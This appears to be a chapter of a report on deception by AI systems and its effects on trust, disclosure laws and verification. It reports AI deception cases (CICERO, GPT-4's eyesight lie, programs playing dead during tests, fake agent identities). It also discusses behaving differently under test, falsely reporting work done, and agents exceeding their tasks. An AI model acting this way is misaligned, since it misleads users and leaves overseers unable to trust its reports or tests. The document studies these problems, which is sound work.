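Suppose a hotel's booking assistant tells a customer that only one room is left when there are twenty. The developer, the hotel and a travel agent who uses the assistant can each blame someone else for the false claim. The developer may have trained the model on sales talk in which such claims are common, the hotel may have told it to create a sense of urgency, or the travel agent may have added an instruction that the hotel never saw.

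Large companies already make it hard to assign blame for a false claim. A sales team can say it followed a script, and the scriptwriter can say the sales team misused it. But an investigator who reads enough emails can often find someone who knew the claim was false.

The booking assistant may mislead customers without anyone having decided that it should. If its developer rewarded it for completed bookings, it could have learned to say that only one room was left because customers who read that booked more often. Discover Magazine describes petrol stations in Germany whose pricing algorithms seemed to move in step with those of competitors, which raised prices for drivers. The magazine points out that nobody had told such systems to cheat.

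The hotel can still be blamed for negligence, even if no one there intended to deceive. It profits from the claim and could have checked it, and it can read the assistant's instructions and conversations more easily than a manager can learn what a salesman said on the phone.

### When a system misleads the people it works for

In these examples, the person misled is a customer or a stranger. *Should My Agent Lie for Me?* (Sarkadi, Mei and Awad, 2023) cites Cristiano Castelfranchi, who also considered software that deceives its own user. Mirsky and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that manages someone's calendar and email and could steer their decisions by choosing which facts to mention. The user would then be wrong about the assistant they rely on to keep them informed.

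The best-known early case is CICERO, a program that Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players make and break alliances to conquer Europe. Meta wanted CICERO to be honest, so it trained the program on a "truthful" subset of the data and taught it to send messages that matched the moves it expected to make.

Park and colleagues read the records of CICERO's games and found many deceptions that Meta's paper had not reported. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England that it would defend England there. Once England believed the promise, CICERO told Germany they were ready to attack. CICERO had arranged the attack before it made the promise, so a change of plan can't explain this broken promise, though it might explain some of the others. In another game, Meta's equipment failed for ten minutes, and CICERO told a player it had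 been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Their survey describes similar behaviour in other systems. A negotiating program learned to feign interest in items that had no value to it so that it could concede them later. Its developers at Meta wrote that it had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". OpenAI's GPT-4 persuaded a human worker to solve an "I'm not a robot" test by claiming to have poor eyesight.

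In an older experiment with artificial life, a safety test removed programs that copied themselves quickly, and some programs came to "play dead" during the test. The Conversation explains this as the result of a goal to survive, not a goal to deceive. But the programs may not have had even a goal to survive, since those that didn't copy quickly during the test remained whether or not anything in them represented survival.

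More recent cases involve agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported agents adopting fake identities. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

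An agent can go beyond its task without deceiving anyone. The Conversation also mentions AutoGPT, an early agent that was asked to research advisers selling improper tax avoidance schemes. It did the research, then tried to alert the British tax authority. That was outside its task, but it didn't require anyone to believe anything false. An agent with a fake identity, however, does mislead whoever accepts it. The two problems are connected because people who can't count on an agent to stay within its task depend more on its account of what it did.

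### Why this worries people who supervise AI

A manager who gives an AI agent 400 invoices to check won't recheck them all, or there would be no point in using it. She reads its summary and looks at a few invoices. If the agent checked 40 but reported checking 400, she is supervising it based on a false belief about its work.

Asking an AI system for its reasons may not reveal deception. Park and colleagues describe a model that gave an elaborate explanation for its choice of suspect in a crime, although measurements showed that it had chosen by race. Requiring a person to approve each step also has limits. Mirsky and colleagues point out that constant requests burden people, and that approval achieves little if the person lacks the time, context or expertise to judge.

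Developers have a similar problem when they decide whether a system is safe to release. If it misleads users in one conversation in 1,000, a developer who runs 3,000 test conversations has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. But this assumes the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it doesn't, more tests of the same kind won't help.

Companies have exploited the same weakness. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars had detected emissions tests and limited pollution during them. The regulators' measurements were accurate, but only for how the cars behaved in a test.

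Sceptics think these cases are better evidence about the tests than about the systems. Diplomacy rewards betrayal and its players expect it, so a program that plays well will probably betray people. Meta's poker program Pluribus bluffed human professionals, but people don't take bluffing at poker as a sign that a player is dishonest elsewhere. Other cases look like imitation. CICERO's remark about a girlfriend is the sort of excuse people type in online games. If an experimenter gives an agent a goal and a story in which lying is the obvious way to reach it, the experiment may be measuring how well the agent continues the story.

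The sceptics are right that most of these cases show what systems can do rather than what they tend to do. Explaining why a system misleads people matters mainly for predicting what it will do next. If it is imitating people, it would probably mislead mainly in situations where people in its training text would lie. If training has made it pursue some outcome, it would probably mislead wherever this helps, including in unfamiliar situations, and be honest when honesty works just as well.

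Researchers can try to separate these explanations by keeping a story the same and changing only whether lying would bring an advantage. CICERO's games don't show which explanation is right. Its promise to England helped the attack, which is consistent with pursuing an outcome, but human players also commonly make such promises.

### Betrayal aversion

People may mind a loss more when another person lets them down than when they lose the same amount by chance. Economists call this betrayal aversion. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) measured it in experiments with 833 people in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States.

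Participants could take 10 points for certain or gamble on 15, with a risk of getting only 8. Each point was worth a dollar in the United States, and the researchers scaled its value in the other countries to local student wages. For some, the result of the gamble depended on another participant, who would get 15 points for being trustworthy and 22 for betraying them. For others, a lottery decided the result, and the payoffs to both people were unchanged. Participants stated the lowest chance of the good result at which they would gamble. On average, they required a chance of about 40% when a lottery decided and 55% when a person did.

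Bohnet and colleagues give a simple model of the difference. Let the good result be worth 1 and the bad result 0, and let betrayal carry an extra psychological cost b. If s is the lowest acceptable chance with the lottery and m the lowest acceptable chance with a person, then

m − (1 − m) × b = s

With s = 0.40 and m = 0.55, b is about 0.33. By this estimate, people who are betrayed feel an extra loss equal to about a third of the difference between the good and bad results.

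The gap was 22 percentage points in the United States but was not statistically significant in Brazil or China. Other researchers doubt that betrayal explains it. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, argue that people may have been reacting to unknown probabilities, because they stated their threshold before learning how many participants were trustworthy. When the researchers controlled for this in their own experiment, they found no betrayal aversion. *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* reports two studies with 841 participants, who were more willing to risk money on a person than on a lottery.

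*Trust Games and Beyond*, a review of this research, describes an experiment by Aimone and colleagues in which participants took the risk 63% of the time when a computer decided the outcome at random and 49% of the time when a person had decided it. Male participants accounted for the difference.

If this aversion is real, it could make people less careful with chatbots. Someone who thinks of a hotel's booking assistant as a device may accept a greater risk of being misled by it than by a salesman, even though people at the hotel decided what to reward the assistant for. But the computer in Aimone's experiment chose at random and said nothing, so it is a poor model of a chatbot that talks like a friend.

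### Do people feel betrayed by machines?

*In AI We Trust* argues that people don't normally feel betrayed by computers, lifts or dogs. But *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* points out that the earliest research on betrayal aversion concerned airbags and the norm that objects shouldn't cause the harm they are meant to prevent. On that view, betrayal doesn't require intent, so a chatbot that a company offers as a health adviser could betray a patient.

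Experiments suggest that people react to machines as something between a person and a device. *Trust in humans and robots* (Schniter, Shields and Sznycer, 2019) reports that participants invested similar amounts with people and with robots programmed to repay as people had, but that their social emotions afterwards differed, depending partly on whether the outcome affected another person.

*When Trust Collides* (2025) compared an agent based on a language model with a program that followed fixed rules in a game of cooperation and betrayal. Most participants (83.3%) condemned betrayal by the agent more, partly because it seemed more deliberate. All the percentages reported are multiples of one thirtieth, so the sample may have been as small as 30. In a repeated trust game described by 谈, 李 and 伍 (2025) in *AI与人谁更可信?* ("Who is more trustworthy, AI or people?"), participants tolerated uncooperative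 behaviour from AI more than from humans. These results are compatible, because people may blame a language-model agent more than a rule-based program but less than a person.

Sarkadi and colleagues asked 424 American participants to judge five stories in which a person or an AI system deceived someone at work. In one, a marketing system made a worse offer look better by exploiting many customers' belief that a quarter is more than a third. This was paltering, because the system misled customers without saying anything false. Participants found deception by AI about as acceptable as deception by humans, with a difference of 0.02 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

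Participants did, however, put about half a point less blame on whoever benefited from the deception when AI had done the deceiving. The effect is small and comes from stories about agents doing their jobs, and nearly half of the people recruited had failed attention checks or not finished. If the effect holds more widely, companies have a reason to let software make their misleading claims.

People also react differently depending on what a machine lies about. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) describes a survey of almost 500 people, who accepted a robot that lied about the world to spare someone pain but objected to one that lied about its own capabilities. When they found a deception unacceptable, they usually blamed someone other than the robot, such as its developers.

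People can also feel betrayed by the firm behind a system. *AI-washing* (2025) varied whether a firm said it used AI and whether it really did. Feelings of betrayal averaged 4.37 when the firm truthfully said it didn't use AI, 5.06 when it used AI and admitted it, and 5.51 when it used AI and denied it. More than half of the increase from 4.37 to 5.51 therefore appeared even when the firm was open about using AI, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the lie.

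People forgive machines less readily than humans for accidents. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* summarises a series of experiments with the rule "People judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes". An employee who misremembered Cursor's login policy could have said that she meant well. By this rule, the same excuse would do little to reduce the blame on Sam, the company's AI support agent.

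One system's behaviour can also damage the reputation of others. In an experiment with 684 people reported in *The AI Double Standard* (2024), a moral wrong by one AI system made participants think worse of AI systems in general, whereas a wrong by one human didn't affect their view of humans. An earlier experiment, which described the wrongdoers as a chatbot and a human assistant, found no significant difference between the two. If the later result is right, one company's dishonest chatbot also harms the reputation of another company's honest one.

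### Differences of kind and of degree

A machine's advantage over a human deceiver can be treated as a difference of degree if the human could match it by hiring more people. With enough staff, a fraudster could hold a million tailored conversations, and a company could have its staff repeat the same false claim in every conversation. Cost, tailoring and repetition are therefore differences of degree. Shamelessness is too, since some people have little shame.

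A difference of degree can still change what people ought to do. The woman has to treat strangers differently once the share of her messages that are honest falls from 95% to 49%, even though a person could have written every fraudulent one.

A machine has nothing at stake when it deceives someone. This looks more like a difference of kind, because even the most secure con artist can be hurt, and hiring more con artists wouldn't change that. *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion* suggests why this could matter. In its experiments, people entrusted with money returned it more often when their partners were averse to betrayal, apparently because they took their partners' position into account. A person may spare someone's feelings without being told to, but a machine will do so only if its training has led it to.

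The other difference in kind is that a machine can systematically mislead people to someone's advantage without anyone knowing or intending it. Something similar can happen in companies when responsibility is spread across many employees, but those employees can usually work out what they are doing together. If a hotel's booking assistant learns from booking figures to claim falsely that only one room is left, there may be nobody who could have confessed. For the hotel's customers, having someone who could confess matters less than having someone check the assistant's claims against the number of empty rooms.

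## What widespread deception does to trust in society

A customer who catches a hotel's booking assistant lying about the last room may doubt the next hotel too, even if it is honest. Many people worry that AI will spread this doubt until nobody can believe a stranger, a photograph or a news report without checking. Surveys show that this worry is common, though the results vary with the question asked.

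### What people say they fear

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 76% said it was extremely or very important to them to be able to tell whether pictures, video and text came from AI or from people. Only 12% were extremely or very confident that they could. Another 53% had little or no confidence, which was realistic, judging by the detection tests described earlier.

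In its survey, Pew Research Center (2025) also asked people to imagine learning that AI had produced something they had liked or found useful. Their reactions varied widely. About half the participants answered each question.

| What they find out | Feel worse | No change | Feel better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A candidate used AI to write a speech | 71% | 25% | 3% |
| AI wrote a news article | 56% | 36% | 7% |
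| A helpful customer service agent was a chatbot | 41% | 53% | 6% |

A customer mostly wants the problem fixed, whereas a voter may take a speech as evidence of what the candidate thinks. These are guesses about how people would feel, and people may act differently in practice.

In an August 2024 survey, 66% of American adults were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. Among AI experts, the figure was 70%, according to Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). About two-thirds of the experts were also extremely or very concerned about AI being used to impersonate people, as was a larger share of the public.

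People mention deception less often when they have to think of it themselves. In June 2025, Pew asked 1,515 people who rated AI's risks to society as high to give their main reason. The most common answer, given by 22%, was that AI makes people dependent or lazy, while 11% said it was hard to tell what was real and 11% mentioned bad uses such as scams and hacking. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults in February 2026 what type of AI first came to mind, 29% said chatbots and 1% said scams, fraud or impersonation.

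The largest international survey, by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, began in November 2024 and covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 64% worried that AI content and bots were manipulating elections. It also reports that 43% had experienced or witnessed harm from AI, but those harms include job loss and loss of privacy, so this figure doesn't measure how many people AI had deceived.

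### Fear for oneself and fear for others

Someone who thinks they would never fall for a fake can still be very concerned about "people" getting inaccurate information. Pew's question about confidence measures something closer to fear for oneself. In the 2026 survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, but only 31% expected a negative effect on themselves. Those answers cover all of AI's possible effects, including those on jobs, so they are weak evidence about deception.

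Sacha Altay and Alberto Acerbi surveyed about 600 people in Britain and 600 in the United States for *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible* (2023). The best predictor of how dangerous people considered misinformation was how much more vulnerable to it they thought others were than themselves. Respondents worried more about strangers than about their friends and family.

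The belief that other people are easily fooled can damage trust even if nobody suspects anybody of lying. Suppose a man tells his neighbour that he has seen a video of the mayor taking a bribe. She is sure he is honest but thinks he can't tell a real video from a fake, so she ignores him. If she overestimates how easily other people are fooled, she will ignore a lot of true information.

### Dennett's counterfeit people

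In a May 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett called for a ban on "counterfeit people", AI systems that can pass as human. He compared them to counterfeit money and said societies had always punished counterfeiting severely "because it undermines the trust on which society depends". Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes his warning that the damage to trust would be enormous even if people learned reliable ways to expose the fakes. This is plausible because even reliable checks take time, and people would need to make them far more often.

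In Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, the philosopher John Danaher sets out the arguments in a short essay by Dennett. People tend to treat anything that talks sensibly as if it had beliefs and desires, which Dennett called taking the "intentional stance". AI imitations of people exploit this tendency, so people can no longer assume they are dealing with a person. The companies and governments that control the imitations can use them to manipulate everyone else. People who get tired of checking may stop paying attention altogether, and Dennett thought democracy could not survive that, because it depends on the informed consent of citizens.

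Some readers accused Dennett of inconsistency. He had long held that a system has beliefs if treating it as having them reliably predicts what it does, so these readers asked what made "counterfeit people" counterfeit. Danaher thinks the objection is bad because a system could have beliefs without being a person.

The comparison with money fits trust in strangers best. A shopkeeper accepts a banknote without knowing its history because any genuine note is as good as another. People who read hotel reviews or count the signatures on a petition similarly accept each one without knowing the person behind it. If half the reviews come from bots, the honest ones become less useful too. But trust in a sister doesn't depend on how many strangers are fake. Cloning her voice is more like forging a signature than a banknote, because it imitates a particular person.

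People also keep using banknotes although some are forged, because forgeries are uncommon and a shop can check a note in seconds. If the analogy holds, the damage from counterfeit people depends on how many there are and how hard it is to check. Dennett seems to have accepted this, since he proposed a digital watermark modelled on the pattern that protects most of the world's currencies.

The philosopher Schliesser (2023), who commented on a draft of Dennett's essay, disputes the history in *Counterfeit digital persons*. He argues that counterfeiting mainly hurt rulers, who wanted control of the currency in which they collected taxes and paid salaries. False coins sometimes even helped trade when gold and silver were scarce. One of his readers, Tim Worstall, distinguished coins made of cheap metal, which destroyed confidence, from coins of the right metal made outside the royal mint, which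 only deprived the king of his fee. This distinction is hard to apply to people. Martin, the chatbot that posed as a widower, gave Anna advice as good as a real widower's but could not be the friend she took it for.

Danaher uses the same history to ask whether educated people have a selfish reason to dislike these systems. Several early studies found that generative AI helped less skilled workers most, which would reduce the advantage of people with advanced degrees. He admits this is speculation and doesn't address Dennett's fears about manipulation. Dennett's argument could be sound even if Danaher is right about the motive.

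The philosopher Tim Sommers objected that the harms Dennett describes do not require convincing artificial persons. A government can flood a country with propaganda, and an app can hold people's attention for hours, without anyone mistaking software for a human. Danaher similarly concludes that the threat to freedom doesn't come mainly from AI's resemblance to people. This is a good objection to Dennett's claims about attention and control, but not to his claim about trust between strangers. Nobody would need to check whether a reviewer exists if software couldn't imitate one. The claim about trust holds up best, but it is also the least dramatic part of Dennett's argument and gives little support to his prediction that counterfeit people could destroy civilisation.

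Schliesser also thinks Dennett asks too much of democracy, since voters have never been well informed, and parties, newspapers and interest groups partly make up for what they don't know. Many important things also still happen in person. One of Schliesser's readers pointed out that a counterfeit person can arrange a date but can't turn up for it. Another replied that school boards had moved their meetings online during the pandemic. Schliesser worries most that governments will overreact to the fear of deception, and that the surveillance they introduce to prevent it will undermine trust.

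### The liar's dividend

Newspapers can inform voters only if voters accept the evidence that newspapers publish. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron pointed out that fakes make genuine evidence easier to deny. A politician caught on a real recording can say it is fake, and the denial becomes more believable as the public learns what deepfakes can do. Chesney and Citron called this advantage the liar's dividend, and a politician can benefit from it without using AI.

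The odds calculation for fluent answers also shows how the dividend works. Suppose voters think there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a senator takes bribes. If he does, a video of it has a 10% chance of appearing. If he doesn't, there is a 0.1% chance that someone will fake one. A video is 100 times as likely if he is guilty, so it multiplies the odds of guilt by 100, and voters should be about 96% sure that he takes bribes. If the chance of a fake rises to 5%, the same video only doubles the odds, and they should be about 33% sure.

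These numbers are invented, but they show that a guilty senator gains when voters believe fakes are common, whether or not they are. Exaggerated news stories about deepfakes could therefore help him as much as the deepfakes themselves. An innocent senator also gains, because voters are less likely to believe a fake video of him. The harm is that voters are less able to tell which senator is guilty.

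Tesla's lawyers tried a similar argument in court in 2023. They resisted questions about Elon Musk's recorded statements on the safety of the company's driver-assistance software, arguing in part that he is often the subject of deepfakes. The judge rejected this because it would let any famous person avoid responsibility for what they had said in public. A court can also question Musk under oath about what he said, which a voter watching a clip can't do.

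In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from falsely calling real scandals misinformation. In five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, they described real political scandals and gave some participants an invented response in which the politician made this claim. In some responses, the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and in others, the politician tried to rally supporters by blaming opponents.

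When participants read about the scandal, both kinds of denial increased support for the politician, including among people from the other party. They also worked better than apologising or saying nothing. When participants saw the scandal on video, the denials had little effect. This makes sense if people thought fake videos were rare, since viewers could see and hear the politician, while readers had to trust the reporter.

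The video result may not last, because the research appeared when convincing AI video was still uncommon. Viewers who now see it every day may be more willing to believe a denial. The experiments also measured support immediately after a single denial, while in a real scandal journalists would then look for witnesses and other recordings.

### What suspicion costs honest people

When people become more suspicious to protect themselves from deception, they also reject some honest people. Suppose Ruth has read about voice cloning and has decided to hang up on any relative who calls from an unknown number and asks for money. Then her grandson Daniel is arrested and has to call her from a police phone to ask for money. Ruth hangs up and calls his usual number, as people are advised to do, but he can't answer because the police have his phone.

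Daniel can ask a lawyer to ring his parents, but other people have fewer alternatives. Suppose a charity that helps tenants with emergency rent gets 200 requests, 150 of them honest. Worried about fraud, it starts requiring a bank statement and a letter from the landlord. The rule stops 45 of the 50 fraudsters, but it also excludes 30 honest tenants who are paid in cash or whose landlords won't write letters. These tenants are probably among those who need help most.

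If fraudsters learned to forge both documents with AI, the rule would do less good, because almost everyone the charity rejected would be an honest person without paperwork.

Honest people also lose when a signal they used to rely on stops working. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied job applications on Freelancer.com, a website where clients hire people for short projects. Employers were willing to pay more for someone whose cover letter was tailored to the job, since writing one took effort and good workers were more likely to do it, but this stopped after language models became common. In Galdin and Silbert's model, if employers could learn nothing about ability from written applications, they would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

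Those percentages come from a simulation and depend on its assumptions, but they suggest that talented beginners would be hurt most. They may have had only the letter to show their ability, whereas experienced freelancers can also point to past work and good reviews.

### Has AI made people trust each other less?

There is little evidence that deception by AI has lowered trust in society. In the General Social Survey, the share of Americans who said most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018, before most people had heard of chatbots or deepfakes. In a Pew poll from 2023–24, after the release of ChatGPT, it was still 34%. A question this broad could miss a change in how people treat strangers online, and if the share falls in future, it will be hard to tell how much of the fall is due to AI rather than politics or other causes.

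Experiments can isolate one cause, but they have mostly measured trust in news rather than in other people. For *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The deepfake left more of them uncertain than deceived, and the uncertain ones trusted news on social media less. Altay and two other colleagues asked 2,735 Americans to judge headlines, between 17% and 83% of which were false. Participants who saw more false headlines trusted the news less afterwards, but they were no worse at telling true headlines from false ones. In the experiments by Schiff and her colleagues, false claims of misinformation did not reduce trust in the media.

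The Melbourne survey found that 46% of people were willing to trust AI systems, but someone who distrusts chatbots may trust her neighbours as much as ever. Studies of behaviour would be more informative than most of these surveys. For instance, researchers could check whether people have become less likely to answer calls from unknown numbers or to help strangers who write to them, and whether the change is largest where AI fraud is most common.

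Even a clear fall in trust might be justified, since fraud may have become more common. Employers on Freelancer.com were right to stop paying more to workers who sent tailored letters once anyone could produce one in seconds, although this made it harder for good workers to stand out.

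## Whether disclosure and warnings protect people

After the complaints about Sam, Anysphere began labelling the AI replies it emails to customers. Lawmakers have mostly chosen this kind of protection, called disclosure, which means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system or AI-made content.

An AI label corrects a false belief about who is speaking. Cursor's customers were also wrong about the login policy and about what Anysphere had decided. The words "AI assistant" under the email would not have corrected those mistakes, though at best they would have prompted a few readers to ask an employee. Anna sold her house partly because a chatbot called Martin claimed to be a widower. Her false belief about the speaker mattered most, and a label would have corrected it.

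Disclosure does less to counter the habits of trust that remain once people know they are dealing with an AI. Participants in Danry and colleagues' study knew that an AI system was judging the headlines, and its wrong verdicts still changed their minds. In Cheng and colleagues' research, flattery had about the same effect whether people thought it came from AI or from a person. The students who talked to Cure, the AI counsellor, knew it was a machine, but some seem to have trusted it more when it described a painful past.

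### What the laws require

The European Union has the broadest rules. Under the current text of the AI Act's *Article 50*, published by the European Commission, developers must design their systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI by the time of the first interaction, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Developers must also put machine-readable marks in AI-made text, images, audio and video. Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that they are artificial, although an obviously artistic or satirical work needs only a notice that doesn't spoil it. AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest needs a label too, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Systems authorised for fighting crime are largely exempt.

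These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act that summer, gives systems already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

The Act's duty to tell people they are talking to AI covers only systems that communicate with them directly, so it doesn't cover a scam worker who pastes ChatGPT's replies into a chat. The Act also leaves out people who use AI for personal purposes, including those who post deepfakes on social media. Someone who regularly earns money by using AI counts as a professional, which seems to mean that a fraudster who clones voices for a living must label his calls. The European Commission names fraud and impersonation among the risks behind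 the rules, but criminals who already break fraud laws are unlikely to follow labelling rules.

California's older law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, is much narrower. It forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity only when the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to sell something or influence a vote. The undisclosed sales bot in Luo's experiment might therefore have been legal in California if everything it said about the product was true. Anyone who discloses the bot is not liable. The law doesn't let individuals sue, according to the legal news site Mondaq. A 2025 bill to amend it, *Bots*, stalled in committee that August.

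A newer Californian law, *SB 243* (2025), covers companion chatbots. According to the California Legislature's analysis in the bill, a company must disclose that its companion is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for human, and it must tell users it knows are minors that they are talking to AI. Most of the law took effect on 1 January 2026, and it exempts bots for customer service, technical support and business operations, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims.

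China's rules, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. Providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI, and must remind them again, for example in a pop-up window, if they show signs of dependence. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists customer service, work assistants and education among the exemptions, as long as they involve no continuing emotional interaction. The summary also suggests that only dependent users must get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. But the full text, translated into Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), requires that reminder for all users, and it is about how long they have used the service rather than the fact that they are talking to AI.

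The table applies these laws to Sam and Martin. The answers are readings of the texts, not court rulings.

| Law | Must Sam disclose? | Must Martin disclose? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Yes | Yes |
| California, bots | Probably not | Probably not |
| California, companions | No | Probably |
| China, 2026 rules | No | Yes |

Other Chinese rules on labelling AI content may still apply to Sam. In Martin's case, the Chinese rules also address harms that disclosure doesn't prevent. They forbid providers from flattering users into emotional dependence or manipulating them into unreasonable decisions, and when a user asks to leave, the service must stop without prolonging the conversation. These rules would ban the guilt-inducing farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps, even when users know the companion is software. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about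 $30,000), but regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service.

### Do labels make people harder to persuade?

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reported the experiment on policy messages that Hedrih later described. Each of the 1,601 participants read one argument written by GPT-4o. One group was told that an AI model had written it, another was told that a human expert had, and a third saw no label.

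Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points out of 100 on average. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but the label changed the effect by only 0.1 points compared with no label. Given the margin of error, the label could have removed at most about 1.7 of the 9.7 points. It also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Older participants responded about three points less to messages labelled as AI-written than to those labelled as human-written.

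Other experiments have found larger effects. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes one in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human. In another, people considered an adviser less competent after learning that it was AI, but were just as willing to use its advice. The findings may conflict partly because researchers measure different things. As Gallegos and colleagues point out, people's ratings of a political message don't necessarily show how much it changes their views.

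It isn't clear that a label should make a message less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues corrected factual errors in the arguments before using them, so readers who changed their minds had some reason to. A label that weakened every AI message equally would also have weakened the conversations in which GPT-4 talked people out of conspiracy theories. People need to doubt false claims more than true ones, but an AI label doesn't show which claims are false. A better test of whether labels protect people would use both true and false messages and measure whether the label helps readers tell them apart.

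### What a missing label suggests

Labels can also make people more trusting of content that has no label. Suppose a video site has 1,000 videos, of which 300 are AI-made. The makers of 290 label them, but the other 10 come from fraudsters, who don't. Without any labels, a viewer who knows that 30% of the videos are AI-made has some reason to doubt each one. With labels, only 10 of the 710 unlabelled videos are AI-made, or about 1.4%, so she can reasonably relax, which leaves her less guarded against the 10 videos made to cheat her.

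Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found a similar effect with fact-checkers' warnings in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). When some false headlines carried a warning, people thought the unmarked false headlines were more accurate than they did when no headlines carried warnings. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, because readers could then see that an unmarked headline was unchecked. This is only indirect evidence about AI labels, because much AI-made content is accurate and labeling it is different from warning that it is false. Gallegos and colleagues' experiment can't settle the question because each participant saw only one message.

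### The price of admitting it

Most disclosure rules don't cover a person who uses AI to help write an email, so the sender decides whether to mention it. Researchers disagree about how much disclosure harms the sender. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people put less trust in professors, managers, analysts and others who disclosed that they had used AI. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Schilke and Reimann think this happens because using AI makes the work seem less legitimate.

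Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues (2025), in *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency*, found little or no penalty when money was at stake. In two experiments with 1,637 participants, one player wrote a message to win another's trust, in some cases with software that suggested how to continue the text. The other player could then send the writer points, which tripled on the way, and the writer decided how many to return.

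In the first experiment, telling the first player about the AI help made no statistically significant difference to how many points they sent or how much they said they trusted the writer. In the second, AI-assisted messages earned slightly fewer points, but disclosure didn't affect this. Writers with AI help finished sooner, so they gained more trust per minute of work. An exploratory analysis suggested that messages earned fewer points when AI had written more of the words.

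The two sets of results may both be right. Students expect a professor to read their essays, so they may feel cheated if software did the grading, whereas people playing a single round with a stranger for ten cents a point aren't owed a handwritten message. Purcell and colleagues say their findings apply mainly to one-off transactions. The help they studied was also modest, since the writer chose which suggestions to keep.

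Where there is a penalty, it rewards people who hide their use of AI. Let D be the trust a sender loses by admitting it, E the trust she loses if someone exposes her, and q the chance of exposure. Hiding it pays when

q × E < D

Schilke and Reimann found that people are trusted less when someone else exposes their AI use than when they admit it themselves. But even if exposure doubled the loss of trust, people who hid their AI use would lose less trust on average than those who admitted it, as long as the chance of exposure was below 50%, and readers are poor at recognising AI writing. A professor who admits using AI would then be trusted less than a colleague who uses it just as much and keeps quiet. If students realised this, they would have reason to doubt the professors who do grade without AI.

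Companies face the same choice with larger sums. Luo's sales bot lost almost 80% of its purchases when it identified itself as a bot. A firm that expected such a loss would have a financial reason to disclose only if it faced a large fine, a good chance of getting caught, or both.

### Checks that don't require spotting a fake

Some protections work even if the imitation is perfect. If Ruth hangs up on a sobbing caller and rings her grandson's usual number, it doesn't matter how good the voice was, because she knows she is now speaking to whoever controls Daniel's number. Calling back takes a few minutes and perhaps some embarrassment, which is little compared with losing $9,000. It fails if she can't reach him, if she uses a number the caller gave her, or if a criminal has persuaded the phone company to transfer Daniel's number to another phone. It also doesn't show whether what the speaker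 says is true. Cursor's customers could have confirmed that Sam's email came from the company, but the login policy would still have been invented.

A family code word, which the FBI recommends, would help when calling back fails because the police have Daniel's phone and he rings from a number Ruth doesn't know. Asking for the word tests whether the caller knows a secret, costs nothing and reveals nothing to any company. But the family has to choose the word in advance and keep it out of messages that a thief could read, and a frightened grandmother has to remember to ask for it. A fraudster can say he hit his head in the crash and can't remember the word, and the real Daniel might forget it too.

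Provenance systems verify the history of a file. Content Credentials, which Adobe, Microsoft and other companies support, attach a signed record of the camera or program that made an image and any later edits. If anyone alters the signed file, the signature no longer matches. The record can help a newspaper show that a photograph came from its own photographer, which would make it harder for a politician to call it fake. But a screenshot usually loses the record, and most genuine pictures never had one, so a missing record proves little. A genuine photograph with a false caption also passes the check. The record may also reveal when, where and with what device someone took a picture, which could endanger a person who filmed the police.

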